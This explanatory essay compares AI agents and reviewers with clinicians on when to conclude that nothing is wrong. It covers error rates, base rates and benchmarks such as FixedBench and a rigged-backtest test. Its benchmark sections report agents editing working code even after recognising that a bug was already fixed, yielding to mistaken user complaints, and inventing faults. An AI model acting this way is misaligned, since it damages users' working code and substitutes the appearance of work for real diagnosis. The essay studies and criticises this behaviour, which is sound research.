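# Teaching AI systems when the right answer is that nothing is wrong

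## What a null finding is and how it can be wrong

AI systems now look for problems by reviewing code, checking mathematical proofs, reading medical scans and asking patients about their symptoms. Often nothing is wrong, and the right answer is to say so. A system can fail by reporting a problem that isn't there or by clearing a case that has one. Reducing one of these errors often increases the other, and much of the research in AI and medicine is about how to manage that trade-off.

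Suppose a user of a software library reports that a function crashes on an empty list. A maintainer fixed the crash last week, but nobody closed the report, and a coding agent (an AI model that can read files, run programs and edit code on its own) is now told to resolve it. The agent should run the steps in the report, see that the crash no longer happens, and find last week's fix in the version history. It might add a test so that the crash can't return unnoticed, and it should reply that the fault is gone and the program needs no change.

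Stale reports like this are probably common. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite an earlier estimate that duplicates can make up as many as 49% of all bug reports, though not every duplicate describes a bug that has already been fixed. On FixedBench, their benchmark of already-fixed bugs, agents made unnecessary changes to working code in 35 to 65% of cases. Agents also give in when a user mistakenly complains mid-task. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents edited source files after more than half of such complaints, and some of those edits broke working code.

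### What counts as a null finding

A null finding is the conclusion that no problem of a particular kind is present. It requires a search for that kind of problem, and it doesn't rule out other kinds. For example, an agent that tries and fails to reproduce a crash in a library has learned something about the crash, but not whether the library leaks memory.

"Undetermined" is a separate answer, meaning that the evidence does not settle whether there is a problem. It would be the right reply if the agent could not install the packages it needed to run the code. People often confuse the two answers, including people who run clinical trials. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), a short note on medical statistics, describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few,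 the trial had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if a worthwhile difference existed. At the usual threshold, a trial of two identical treatments also comes out significant about 5% of the time, so this one would have looked "negative" about 95 times in 100 whether the treatments differed or not. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, when their result was actually undetermined. Some doctors have proposed "not yet diagnosed" as an explicit label for undetermined cases, and Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, recommends it for cases that are still unclear when the patient leaves.

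A refusal differs from a null finding because a model that refuses has declined the task, and nobody learns anything about the case. The word "abstention" can be confusing here, because Gloaguen and colleagues use it for a correct null finding, while other researchers use it for declining to answer a question. Gloaguen and colleagues score abstention by checking that the agent left the program's code unchanged, so an agent that gave up would get the same score as one that correctly found nothing wrong.

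Silence can also be mistaken for a null finding. *Blood-borne virus testing in European emergency departments* (Smout, Ruf and colleagues, 2025) reviews programmes that test emergency patients for HIV and hepatitis. Most contact only the patients who test positive, on the principle that no news is good news. If a nurse forgets to draw the sample, the patient hears nothing and may conclude that the test was negative. Similarly, a code scanner that crashed on start-up can produce the same empty list of warnings as one that read every line and found no fault.

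### Four outcomes and how to count them

If the truth about each case is known, and the model either reports a problem or returns a null finding, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The case has a problem | The case is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **The model reports a problem** | Correct report (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The model returns a null finding** | Miss (false negative) | Correct null finding (true negative) |

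A clean case is one where the right answer is a null finding. This table has no cell for "undetermined", so an evaluation that allows that answer has to count it separately.

Two measures come from reading down the columns. Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that the model reports as faulty, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it reports as clean. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate them with 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. The test in question divides the blood level of a prostate protein by the volume of the gland and flags any man above a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.08 it flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It cleared only 263 of the 1,663 men without such cancer, a specificity of 16%, and so produced 1,400 false alarms. (The example treats the biopsy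 as always right. Anyone who tests an AI model needs some comparable way of knowing which cases are clean, and that is often the hard part.)

Moving the cut-off changes both sensitivity and specificity without making the blood test any better or worse at telling sick men from well ones. At 0.15, sensitivity falls to 72% and specificity rises to 57%; at 0.05, sensitivity is 99.6% and specificity is 3%. In the same way, a developer can reduce a model's false alarms just by raising its threshold for reporting a problem, but the model will then miss more real problems. The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

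### Why the base rate matters

Someone who has just received a result wants to know something else, namely how likely that result is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of reported problems that are real. The negative predictive value is the share of null findings that are correct. Both depend on the base rate, the share of all cases that have a problem, which doctors call prevalence. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formulas:

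Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Negative predictive value = [specificity × (1 − base rate)] ÷ [specificity × (1 − base rate) + (1 − sensitivity) × base rate]

In one example, 75% of the patients given a liver scan had an abnormal liver. Of the 263 abnormal scans, 231 were correct (88%), as were 54 of the 81 normal ones (67%). If only 25% of patients had an abnormal liver, 45% of abnormal scans and 95% of normal ones would be correct.

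Here, a reviewer is an AI model that judges whether something made by others is faulty. Suppose a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 pieces of code.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases | 100 | 10 |
| Correct reports | 90 | 9 |
| Misses | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Correct null findings | 810 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8.3% |
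| Negative predictive value | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy of the reviewer | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of always answering "nothing wrong" | 90% | 99% |

At a base rate of 10%, half of the problems it reports are real. At 1%, about one in twelve is, and a programmer who checks every report will spend most of the time on false alarms. The reviewer itself is the same in both columns. (Real tests are a little less tidy: Monaghan and colleagues note that sensitivity and specificity can themselves shift somewhat from one population to another.)

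The last two rows show why accuracy alone proves little. A program that prints "nothing wrong" without opening the file is as accurate as the reviewer at a base rate of 10% and much more accurate at 1%. At the lower rate, 99% of its null findings are correct, but its sensitivity of zero shows that it detects no faults. Another check, suggested by Altman and Bland, is to compare the probability of a problem before and after the test. At a base rate of 10%, a null finding from the reviewer cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to 1.2%, while one from the constant program leaves it at 10%.

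The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* gives counts for 122,355 women who had mammograms, 726 of whom had breast cancer. The mammograms flagged 629 of those cancers and were correct for 96.7% of all the women. Telling every woman that she did not have breast cancer would have been correct 99.4% of the time but would have found none of the cancers.

People also drift towards the constant answer. *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* calls this habit "playing the odds", where a clinician picks the harmless explanation in an ambiguous case because harmless explanations are more common. One participant working through exam questions could not remember the normal range for a thyroid hormone, so assumed the patient's result was normal. That guess will usually be right over many patients, but it provides no information about this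 particular patient.

### Action bias and premature closure

Action bias is the tendency to act, or to report a problem, where doing nothing would be right. A person or AI system can show this bias even after understanding the case correctly. Gloaguen and colleagues found in one agent's logs that it often edited the code after acknowledging that the bug was already fixed. Doctors do something similar with older people. Many older people have bacteria in their urine that do not make them ill, and antibiotics do not help such patients. Yet Pescatore, Niforatos and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence-Informed Practice*, report surveys in which nearly half of physicians prescribed antibiotics in this situation while knowing that the patient had no true infection.

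*Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes omission bias, the opposite of action bias, as judging harm from one's own action to be worse than the same harm from inaction. A doctor might withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient with mild symptoms because a bleed caused by the drug seems worse than damage left by the stroke.

Premature closure is easy to mistake for that opposite, since it too involves stopping. It means accepting a conclusion before adequately checking it, and the conclusion can be a fault or a null finding. (Whether it deserves the name of bias is disputed: Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, argue that it follows from too much confidence in an early idea.)

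Stopping an investigation early can produce a false alarm about one illness and miss another. Suppose an older patient arrives at an emergency department confused and weak, and a urine test comes back positive. Pescatore and colleagues warn that clinicians who fixate on this result may stop investigating, although most such results in these patients reflect harmless bacteria. If they stop, the patient is treated for an infection that does not exist, and the actual cause of the confusion goes unexamined.

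It can also lead to a missed diagnosis. *Delayed Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Weingart, James and Schiff, 2020) describes a 60-year-old woman with a breast lump. The radiologist graded the images "probably benign", a category between benign and suspicious, and added that a suspicious lump on examination should be biopsied without delay. That report was closer to "undetermined, look again" than to a null finding, but the physician assistant who had felt the lump treated it as a null finding and ordered no biopsy. Five months later the lump had grown. A mix-up over the surgeon's appointment added another eight weeks, and by then the cancer had spread to her spine. Nobody can know whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome.

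A reviewer can also settle too early on the wrong fault, and the two-by-two table hides this error. Newman-Toker describes a 44-year-old man whose doctors provisionally diagnosed inflamed blood vessels in the brain. Over the following months, they began recording the diagnosis as certain, while repeated scans showed the lesions growing. He had a brain tumour. Because the table records only whether something was wrong, it would count the doctors' report as correct. A reviewer that flags a faulty program for an invented reason would get the same undeserved credit.

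### How language models learn to answer

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. This stage gives the model knowledge and fluency but does not by itself make it a careful reviewer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For coding tasks, the reward often depends on whether the repaired program passes a set of tests. If nearly every training task contains a bug, leaving the code alone almost never gets a reward, so the model will seldom do it. Gloaguen and colleagues think this is the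 likely source of the action bias they measured, though they did not train models to test the idea. The opposite problem arises if nearly every training case is clean and the reward is for being right, because always answering "nothing wrong" then scores very well.

### Why compare with medicine

Clinicians are a useful comparison because many of the people they see are well or have something that will pass. In *Managing diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, Alam, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues (2017) suggest that uncertainty is greatest for family doctors, whose patients often have symptoms that do not yet point to a particular illness. They also warn that a doctor who pursues certainty through a "correct diagnosis" is likely to settle on one too soon. A search of sixteen databases found only ten studies of how doctors cope with uncertainty, mostly of low to moderate quality.

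Doctors also have to learn when to stop. In *Kairos in diagnostics*, Hofmann and Wiesing (2024) point out that a diagnostic search can end too early, when useful information was still to come, or too late, when further tests would not help the patient and only delayed treatment. A coding agent faces a similar choice every time it could run one more test. Its training and instructions incline it to stop or continue, whereas a doctor may be moved by the fear of leaving an infection untreated. A method that teaches clinicians restraint therefore still has to be shown to work on models.

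## How clinicians learn to hold back

### Why doctors lean towards acting

Doctors have to learn restraint partly because their profession first teaches them the opposite. In *Decision rules, types of error, and their consequences in medical diagnosis*, the sociologist Thomas Scheff (1963) argued that doctors in doubt keep suspecting illness, because dismissing a sick patient seems worse than treating a well one. He contrasted this with the law, where a court in doubt acquits because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one. The medical rule makes sense if untreated disease usually gets worse and a mistaken diagnosis does little lasting harm. Scheff doubted both assumptions, because many illnesses pass without treatment and people who are told they are ill may begin to live as though they were.

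In one survey of 14,867 chest films for tuberculosis, readers raised 1,216 false alarms and missed 24 cases. Most people in such a survey are healthy, so even an impartial reader would make more false alarms than misses, and the imbalance doesn't prove bias. Leaning towards a diagnosis of illness may also have been sensible there, since a second test does little harm compared with letting tuberculosis spread, but it does more damage when the next step is an operation.

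The standard example is a study of tonsils by the American Child Health Association, published in *Physical defects* (1934), its survey of New York schoolchildren. Harry Bakwin, a New York paediatrician, retold the study in 1945 in an attack on the medical fads of the day. According to Time's *Doctor, Spare the Scalpel*, a news report on Bakwin's article, 61% of 1,000 eleven-year-olds had already lost their tonsils. Doctors examined the other 39% and advised surgery for nearly half of them. A second group of doctors examined the children the first group had passed and advised surgery for nearly half of those. A third group examined the rest, which left only 65 children whose tonsils every doctor had judged sound.

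Retellings differ in the details. The blog Safer Healthcare Ireland (2011) quotes the health researcher John Wennberg, who gives rates of 40% for the second round and 44% for the third. With "nearly half" in the first round, those rates would leave slightly more than 65 children. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, a medical review, describes the 65 as the only children who had not had the operation, which can't be right because about 390 still had their tonsils when the examinations began. A steady rate of 45% fits the totals best, reducing 390 children to 215, then 118, then 65.

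Each group of doctors chose about the same share of the children it saw for surgery, as if it were picking out the worse half. If the first group had found the diseased tonsils, the second should have found few more. The study shows that the doctors were not applying one consistent standard, but it can't give a false-alarm rate because nobody had an independent way of knowing which tonsils needed to come out. The operations were also risky, and Bakwin blamed them for about 80 deaths a year from anaesthetic overdoses alone.

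The study's design also followed Scheff's rule. In Wennberg's account, the association sent children back for another examination to make sure that nobody who needed the operation went without it. The accounts mention no second opinion for the children doctors had chosen for surgery.

Repeated checking can do the same thing to a software reviewer. A reviewer with 90% specificity raises a false alarm in 10% of clean cases. If a developer runs it three times and acts on any report, the figure rises to 27%, assuming that the runs make their errors independently. (Runs of the same model probably share many errors, so the real increase would be smaller.)

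Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician who catalogued the biases that affect diagnosis, calls a doctor's tendency to act "commission bias". He traces it to the duty to do good, which can make a doctor feel that only active treatment will protect the patient. He says overconfident doctors are more prone to it, but that it is less common than omission bias, the reluctance to cause harm by acting. A catalogue like this describes biases but doesn't measure how often they change decisions.

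Doctors also get clearer feedback when they miss a disease than when they treat a healthy patient. If a doctor misses a cancer, the patient may come back much sicker and may sue. If a surgeon removes a child's healthy tonsils, the child usually recovers, and the surgeon has no reason to think anything went wrong.

### Tolerating uncertainty

A doctor who holds back usually has to leave a question open for a while, and some doctors find this much harder than others. Researchers study this difference as uncertainty tolerance. In *Experiences of the Management of Uncertainty Amongst Musculoskeletal First Contact Practitioners*, Parselle and May (2025) quote the usual definition, by Hillen and colleagues: "the set of negative and positive psychological responses" that follow when a person becomes aware of not knowing something. These responses can be thoughts, feelings or behaviour.

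The model begins with a source of uncertainty, such as a known risk that may or may not come about, conflicting test results, or a patient with several illnesses that affect one another. Suppose a patient has unexplained headaches. One doctor may see the uncertainty as a threat, feel anxious and order a scan. Another may find it interesting, examine the patient again and arrange to meet in a week. Experience, workload and support from colleagues influence how a doctor responds.

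*Mapping Educational uncertainty stimuli to support health professions educators* (Lazarus, Gouda-Vossos and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who tolerates uncertainty as able to admit it, act on the information available and adjust as more arrives. An intolerant person ignores the uncertainty or gives up. By that standard, a doctor who sends every puzzling patient home is no more tolerant than one who scans them all. The definition applies only to people who know they are uncertain, so it doesn't cover a doctor who is confidently wrong.

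Lazarus and colleagues report that doctors who respond less well to uncertainty seem more likely to order too many tests and to make decisions for patients instead of with them, though the strongest evidence links low tolerance to the doctors' own distress and burnout. Parselle and May studied nine physiotherapists who are the first to see patients with muscle and joint problems in English general practices. One said that uncertainty can lead to extra blood tests and imaging, which cost money and may turn a healthy person into a patient. Another said that tests can reassure falsely, since a cancer may not appear on an X-ray until it is quite advanced.

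Most of this evidence is correlational, and much of it comes from questionnaires in which clinicians rate their own reactions. Difficulty bearing uncertainty might exhaust clinicians, or exhaustion might make uncertainty harder to bear; Lazarus and colleagues say researchers are still investigating which causes which. A doctor with sicker patients may have good reason both to feel uneasy and to order more tests. A count of tests can't show how many were unnecessary unless somebody checks what the patients turned out to have.

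### What changes with experience

In *‘I was a bit hasty … I was a young resident!’*, Belhomme, Lescoat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 residents, doctors in specialist training, at a French university hospital, each about a situation in which they had felt particularly uncertain. The resident quoted in the title remembered wanting to solve every problem immediately. Now more experienced, the resident takes more time, goes back over the patient's file and checks what has already happened. Inexperience could apparently lead to avoidance as well as haste. Another resident remembered not wanting to see a patient at all and trying to get the senior consultant to go instead.

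One of the more experienced residents described a Friday decision about a man with cancer that might have spread. She judged that he was in no danger for the next two days, knew that the hospital had no free beds that weekend, and thought he could come in the following week. She concluded that finding out whether the cancer had spread could wait, though she expected the weekend to be hard on the family.

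In some models of medical decision-making, the clinician first asks whether more information could settle the matter. Only one of the 14 residents described doing this. The others responded mainly to the situation, especially its urgency. They asked someone senior if a patient needed treatment at once, and looked for the answer themselves if the problem could wait.

Sharing a decision could make doctors more comfortable without making them more restrained. One resident had a patient whose doctors suspected her lymphoma had returned, though numerous biopsies had failed to prove it. The team met and approved a trial treatment anyway. The resident doubted that any of the doctors would have treated her if they had been deciding alone, and said that deciding together relieved each of them. The treatment may have been right, but the meeting had produced no new evidence about the lymphoma, so the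 relief came from sharing responsibility.

Belhomme and colleagues relied on volunteers' memories from one hospital, and they compared junior and senior residents rather than following the same people over time. They did not judge whether the residents' decisions were good, and they leave open whether feeling comfortable is a reliable sign of managing uncertainty well.

McMahon, Spooner and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Paediatricians Manage Comfort with Uncertainty in Clinical Decision-Making*, studied more senior doctors using a case that had a right answer. They showed 34 Irish paediatricians a video about a five-year-old girl with a soft heart murmur. She has no symptoms, and the murmur gets quieter when she sits up. It is an "innocent" murmur, a harmless sound common in healthy children. Her mother insists on a heart scan, and the doctor gives in. Mother and daughter then face a two-year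 wait for a specialist, by which time both have taken the referral as a sign that the girl has heart trouble.

Almost all the paediatricians said they would tell the family that the murmur was innocent and needed no follow-up. One listed the findings that pointed away from disease: the child kept up with her friends, was never breathless, and had normal pulses and enough oxygen in her blood. Others said what would have changed their minds, such as a harsh murmur, poor growth or weak pulses. A doctor with 26 years' experience complained that some colleagues order more tests to make up for a poor history when they should be getting a better one.

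McMahon and colleagues interpret these answers using definitions from Ilgen and colleagues (2019), who separate certainty from comfort. Certainty is confidence in one's interpretation of the case, and comfort is confidence in one's ability to act. A doctor can be comfortable while uncertain, and the safe action may be to wait. A doctor can also be certain but uncomfortable, for example when they know which disease a patient has but not how to treat it.

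Both sets of interviews suggest that experienced doctors not only feel calmer but also recognise the kind of situation they are in, collect the facts that would change the decision, plan for the patient getting worse and keep watching. Some still feel bad while doing this. One emergency paediatrician described concern as a tension in the abdomen that a doctor has to "embrace". Lazarus and colleagues describe studies in which medical students learned to think and act better under uncertainty, though their feelings about it stayed largely negative.

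Even a confident doctor may not hold back in practice. Most of the paediatricians said they would sometimes refer a child with an innocent murmur because they could not calm the parents. Coding agents have a similar weakness when they edit working code after a user's mistaken complaint. In both cases the assessment may be sound, but someone else is pressing them to act. The paediatricians may have shown more restraint in the study than they would in a busy clinic, because they were discussing a video of a straightforward case with an interviewer who worked in a children's heart department.

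### What teaching achieves

*The ubiquity of uncertainty* (Moffett, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) covers 97 studies of how students in the health professions learn to deal with uncertainty. In these studies, formal teaching, such as art classes and structured case presentations, was infrequent. Students more often met uncertainty indirectly, on hospital placements or in group work on a case.

Anatomy teachers have written "grey cases", which leave important facts unknown on purpose. In SNAPPS, a format for presenting cases, the student summarises the patient's history, narrows down and compares the possible diagnoses, then must ask the supervisor about whatever remains unclear before planning what to do. Ordinary teaching can instead hide uncertainty. Lazarus and colleagues describe research on a "medic filter", where science lecturers short of time remove most of the uncertainty from their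 material, and their students come to see medical knowledge as a set of fixed facts.

Some medical schools run programmes related to uncertainty tolerance, but it is hard to tell which part of the teaching matters. The programmes that Patel and colleagues reviewed used activities such as group work on cases, reflection and tactical decision games. Lazarus and colleagues point out that none of the studies in that review explicitly stated the source of uncertainty it had used. If students improve after working on a case in a group, a teacher can't tell whether the case, the teamwork or the tutor made the difference.

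Many studies also rely on what students say about themselves. For example, *Systems thinking as the integrative competency in undergraduate Family Medicine education* (Zaidi, Alghalyini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a four-week course in Saudi Arabia that taught "clinical courage", the willingness to engage thoughtfully with a patient despite incomplete information. Immediately after the course, 96 of the 126 students filled in a 42-item questionnaire. Their average scores in its seven areas ranged from 3.90 to 4.27 out of 5. There were no earlier scores for comparison, and nobody tested how the students handled an uncertain case. The answers to different items were also extremely consistent with one another, so the questionnaire may largely have measured how much each student liked the course.

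Programmes for struggling residents sometimes reassess them after coaching. Swatan, Ummah and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for remediating clinical reasoning skill deficits in underperforming residents*, reviewed 20 studies and found only two that specifically examined clinical reasoning outcomes. In one, 51 of 53 trainees passed a reassessment after faculty coaching. That is better evidence than a self-rating, but the trainees could have passed without learning when to leave a healthy patient alone.

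A convincing test of restraint would give trainees a mix of sick and healthy patients, then count both unnecessary treatments and missed illnesses. Counting missed illnesses matters because a course that made students comfortable with waiting could raise their questionnaire scores and reduce the number of tests they order, but also cause them to miss more illnesses.

### What could carry over to a model

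Practice on normal cases is the easiest lesson for AI developers to borrow from clinicians. Parselle and May interviewed a physiotherapist, qualified for 34 years, who worried about junior colleagues because the job requires knowing what isn't normal, and "unless you've seen a lot of normal, you can't". Radiology teachers apply this idea by putting normal images into practice sets. An AI developer can include working code and correct proofs in its training cases, along with some "grey" ones where the right answer is "undetermined".

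Seeing normal cases is not enough to teach restraint, however. The doctors who examined New York's schoolchildren had presumably seen many healthy throats, but they got no feedback on when to hold back, because nobody could show them which operations had been unnecessary. A developer may have an advantage over a medical school here. If the developer knows that a program is correct, the scoring procedure can reward the model for leaving it alone and penalise it for inventing a fault, thousands of times over. This works only where someone has established that nothing is wrong.

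Experienced clinicians also plan explicitly for being wrong. The resident with the Friday patient had a date for checking again, and the Irish paediatricians told parents which changes meant they should bring the child back, a practice called safety-netting. A coding agent could do the same by naming the result that would show it had missed a problem and writing a test to detect it. But a doctor can keep watching a patient, whereas an agent may stop running as soon as it has answered, so a person or another program would have to carry out its plan.

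Other parts of the medical experience may have no counterpart in AI. Nobody can sue a model for malpractice, although they may sue the company that sells it. Shame can make a doctor hide uncertainty or pass a patient to someone else, and a teacher can ease that shame by admitting to their own doubts, but there is little reason to assume that this would help a model. When a patient returns, the doctor can correct a mistake and learn from it, whereas a deployed model usually learns from a case only if its developers collect the outcome and train on it. Waiting is also riskier when a fault will not become apparent in time, as with a security hole that an attacker may be the first to notice.

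These differences support the more general objection that the analogy explains nothing. Doctors order needless tests because they are anxious, proud or afraid of being blamed. If a model has none of these motives, calling its unnecessary edits "action bias" only gives a software defect a medical name.

Incentives can produce the same behaviour without the same motives. A calm doctor could follow Scheff's rule, because it is only a judgement about which mistake is worse. Reinforcement learning can build a similar judgement into a model. If the scoring procedure takes away ten points for a missed bug and one for a false alarm, training will favour reporting a bug on fairly weak evidence. A training set with almost no clean cases will have the same effect. The case of the students whose behaviour improved while their feelings stayed negative suggests that, even in people, behaviour can be partly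 independent of motives.

This reply supports only part of the analogy. Similar behaviour can have different causes, and a remedy has to act on the cause. Methods that have worked on doctors by changing incentives, such as altering the mix of cases or the penalty for a false alarm, are reasonable to try on a model. Reflective diaries and museum visits are meant to change how students experience doubt, so their success with students would be a poor reason to expect them to work on a model.

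## Measuring which way a model errs

Before changing a model's training cases or penalties, a developer needs to know which error the model makes more often. If a reviewing model already misses faults, a developer who assumes it raises too many false alarms and trains it to report less will make it miss more.

To measure which way a model errs, a developer has to test it on clean and faulty cases of the same kind. If the faulty programs in a test came from students and the clean ones from a professional library, a model could score well just by judging the style of the code. The developer also has to report the rates of missed faults and false alarms separately, since a model can be nearly perfect on one and useless on the other.

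### Pairs that differ in one detail

Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues built a test like this from trading strategies in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026). A backtest runs a strategy on past prices to estimate what it would have earned. It is easy to rig, for example with code that uses tomorrow's price to choose today's trade. The benchmark has 48 pairs of backtests. The two in each pair use the same strategy, dates and style of code, but only one has a flaw in its method. The clean versions include the precautions a careful researcher would take, such as realistic trading costs.

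Ulesov and colleagues gave the code to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, and varied the prompt, the written instructions for the task.

| Prompt | Flaws found (of 48) | False alarms (of 48 clean cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws, with no list of types | 35 | 45 |
| The same, with a list of eight types of flaw | 48 | 10 |
| The list, plus a warning that clean cases are common | 48 | 0 |

With the open-ended prompt, the model flagged more clean strategies than rigged ones. Many of the false alarms were about the precautions. In one, the model called the costs unrealistic and cited the line that set realistic ones. This criticism might have passed for a useful finding without a clean version to compare it with.

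Three of the four models that Ulesov and colleagues tested with the last prompt found every flaw, so they would rank equal on sensitivity alone. But DeepSeek raised no false alarms, while GPT-4.1 mini raised 8 and GPT-4o mini raised 38. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, since 35% of their highest-confidence judgements on clean cases were false alarms.

DeepSeek raised no false alarms on 48 clean cases, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 7.4%. A team that used it on 1,000 clean strategies might have to deal with dozens of false alarms.

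### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

FixedBench, the benchmark of already-fixed bugs by Gloaguen and colleagues, takes its 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each task, the researchers applied the project's own fix, recorded it as the latest change in the version history, and gave the agent the original bug report. The agent could run the program, read the history, and edit comments, documentation and tests, but any change to the program's code counted as a failure. The researchers call the share of tasks left unedited the "abstention rate".

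Even the best of the five models tested, all from early 2026, edited working code in about 35% of the tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, left unedited under four different prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 36.5% | 56.5% |
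| Reproduce the fault, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the fault; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 88.5% | 80.5% |

Telling an agent to reproduce the fault, with no other change to the prompt, did not help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini slightly worse. The prompt then said "Then fix the issue", without saying what to do if there was no issue. Adding permission to change nothing greatly improved the results. A blog post from ETH Zurich, where most of the FixedBench team works, describes a related run on 235 tasks, many of them from less well-known projects. In that run, GPT-5.4 mini left the code unedited in 24% of tasks by default, in 30% when told to reproduce the fault and in 77% when also told that it could abstain. Reproduction alone helped slightly in this run instead of hurting, but the permission again brought a large gain.

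An agent sometimes edits working code because it hasn't checked whether anything is wrong. When Sonnet was given only the bug report, it checked the version history in 64% of the runs where it left the code unedited and in 31% of the runs where it edited the code. It was also more likely to have first tried to reproduce the fault in the runs where it made no edits.

But agents often recognised that the bug was fixed and edited anyway. With the bug report alone, Sonnet had acknowledged the existing fix in about a quarter of the runs where it made needless edits. The comparison between the last two prompts is more striking. Sonnet recognised the fix in 79.5% of runs when told only to reproduce the fault, and in 81.0% when it also had permission to change nothing, which is practically the same. Yet it left 65.5% of tasks unedited in one condition and 80.5% in the other. So with the reproduction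 prompt, at least 14% of all runs must have involved an agent that knew the bug was gone and changed the code regardless. That is about two in five of the runs with needless edits. (These figures are approximate, because another model labelled the logs. Human labels for 50 runs confirmed about four-fifths of the behaviours it reported.)

In 87% of the runs with needless edits, Sonnet changed code unrelated to the reported fault, and in 47% it made changes that had no real effect on the program. The ETH Zurich post describes a run in which another model, GLM-5, found that an earlier change had fixed the bug, then wrongly identified a different bug elsewhere and edited the code to fix it without checking whether the edit did anything.

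More reasoning effort barely helped. When Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at four effort levels, the share of cases left unedited rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, well within the margin of error. Better evidence helped somewhat. When the project already contained a test showing that the bug was fixed, the share rose to 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and 72.7% for Sonnet. Without the version history or a working installation, it fell to about 50% for both, though the prompt that allowed the model to make no change still raised it to 85.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and 72.9% for Sonnet.

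An agent that gives up also leaves the code unedited, so FixedBench may overstate how well some models do. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) reports a smaller test that counted agents that decided to submit no change separately from those that ran out of steps. All four models edited correct code in 60 to 90% of their runs. Only GPT-5 regularly chose to change nothing, in 40% of its runs. The test had ten tasks, each run five times per model, so these percentages are imprecise.

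### Bugs that somebody has half fixed

The prompt that allowed the agent to make no change seems to work only when the fix already in the code is correct. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weak model, GPT-5 nano, try to repair the original bugs, and kept 150 tasks in which its repair failed the project's tests. They applied the failed repair and gave the agent the bug report as before, so the right response was now to edit the code.

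With the bug report alone, GPT-5.4 mini left 77.3% of these broken programs unedited. With the prompt that had done best on working code, it left 93.6% unedited. Sonnet's rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. The agents also did badly when they did edit. Even without the extra instructions, they solved only 5.3% and 8.7% of the tasks. Someone else's failed repair made the bugs much harder for them to fix, since they had solved 24.4% and 27.3% of the same bugs without it.

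The two tests together show that the prompt made the agent more reluctant to edit but no better at telling a good fix from a bad one. At its most restrained, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 88.5% of tasks where the fix was right and 93.6% of tasks where it was wrong. An agent that decided at random whether to edit would have left the code alone equally often in both groups. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because tasks that GPT-5 nano failed are harder than average. Still, a developer who had measured only the already-fixed bugs would have adopted the prompt, believing it had solved the problem.

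The same prompt did no harm on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix. GPT-5.4 mini solved 65.5% of them with the prompt and 60.8% without it. The agents may have detected when somebody had already worked on a bug and treated that as a sign that the work was finished, which would explain all three results. A test of restraint therefore needs some faulty cases that look correct.

Prompts that tell an agent to resist criticism have the same weakness. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* reports that they protect correct work only by making the agent reject valid hints too. Its main summary score, balanced accuracy, is designed to expose this by averaging the share of working parts that the agent keeps after a mistaken complaint and the share of broken parts that it repairs after a justified one. An agent that ignores every complaint scores 100% on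 the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%.

### What happens when a model keeps looking

Automated tools often ask a model to fix a program, then give it the result and ask again until it finds nothing more to fix. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied this loop with 800 programming competition submissions, some correct and some not. The model saw only the current version of the program and could not run tests. Its instructions mentioned that the program might have no bugs.

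The repair rate is the chance that a round of editing fixes a broken program, and the damage rate is the chance that it breaks a working one. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small edit per round, its measured repair rate was 6.2% and its damage rate was 29.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the rates were 4.1% and 42.4%.

Whether another round is worth running depends on how many programs are broken. It increases the number of working programs only if

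repair rate × share broken > damage rate × share working.

At Gemini's rates, that requires more than about 83% of the programs to be broken already. The balance between repairs and damage was better when the model rewrote the whole file instead of patching it. Starting from faulty programs, Gemini repaired 10.1% and damaged 7.3% this way, so the loop did some good. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a small patch may need another patch to compensate for it.

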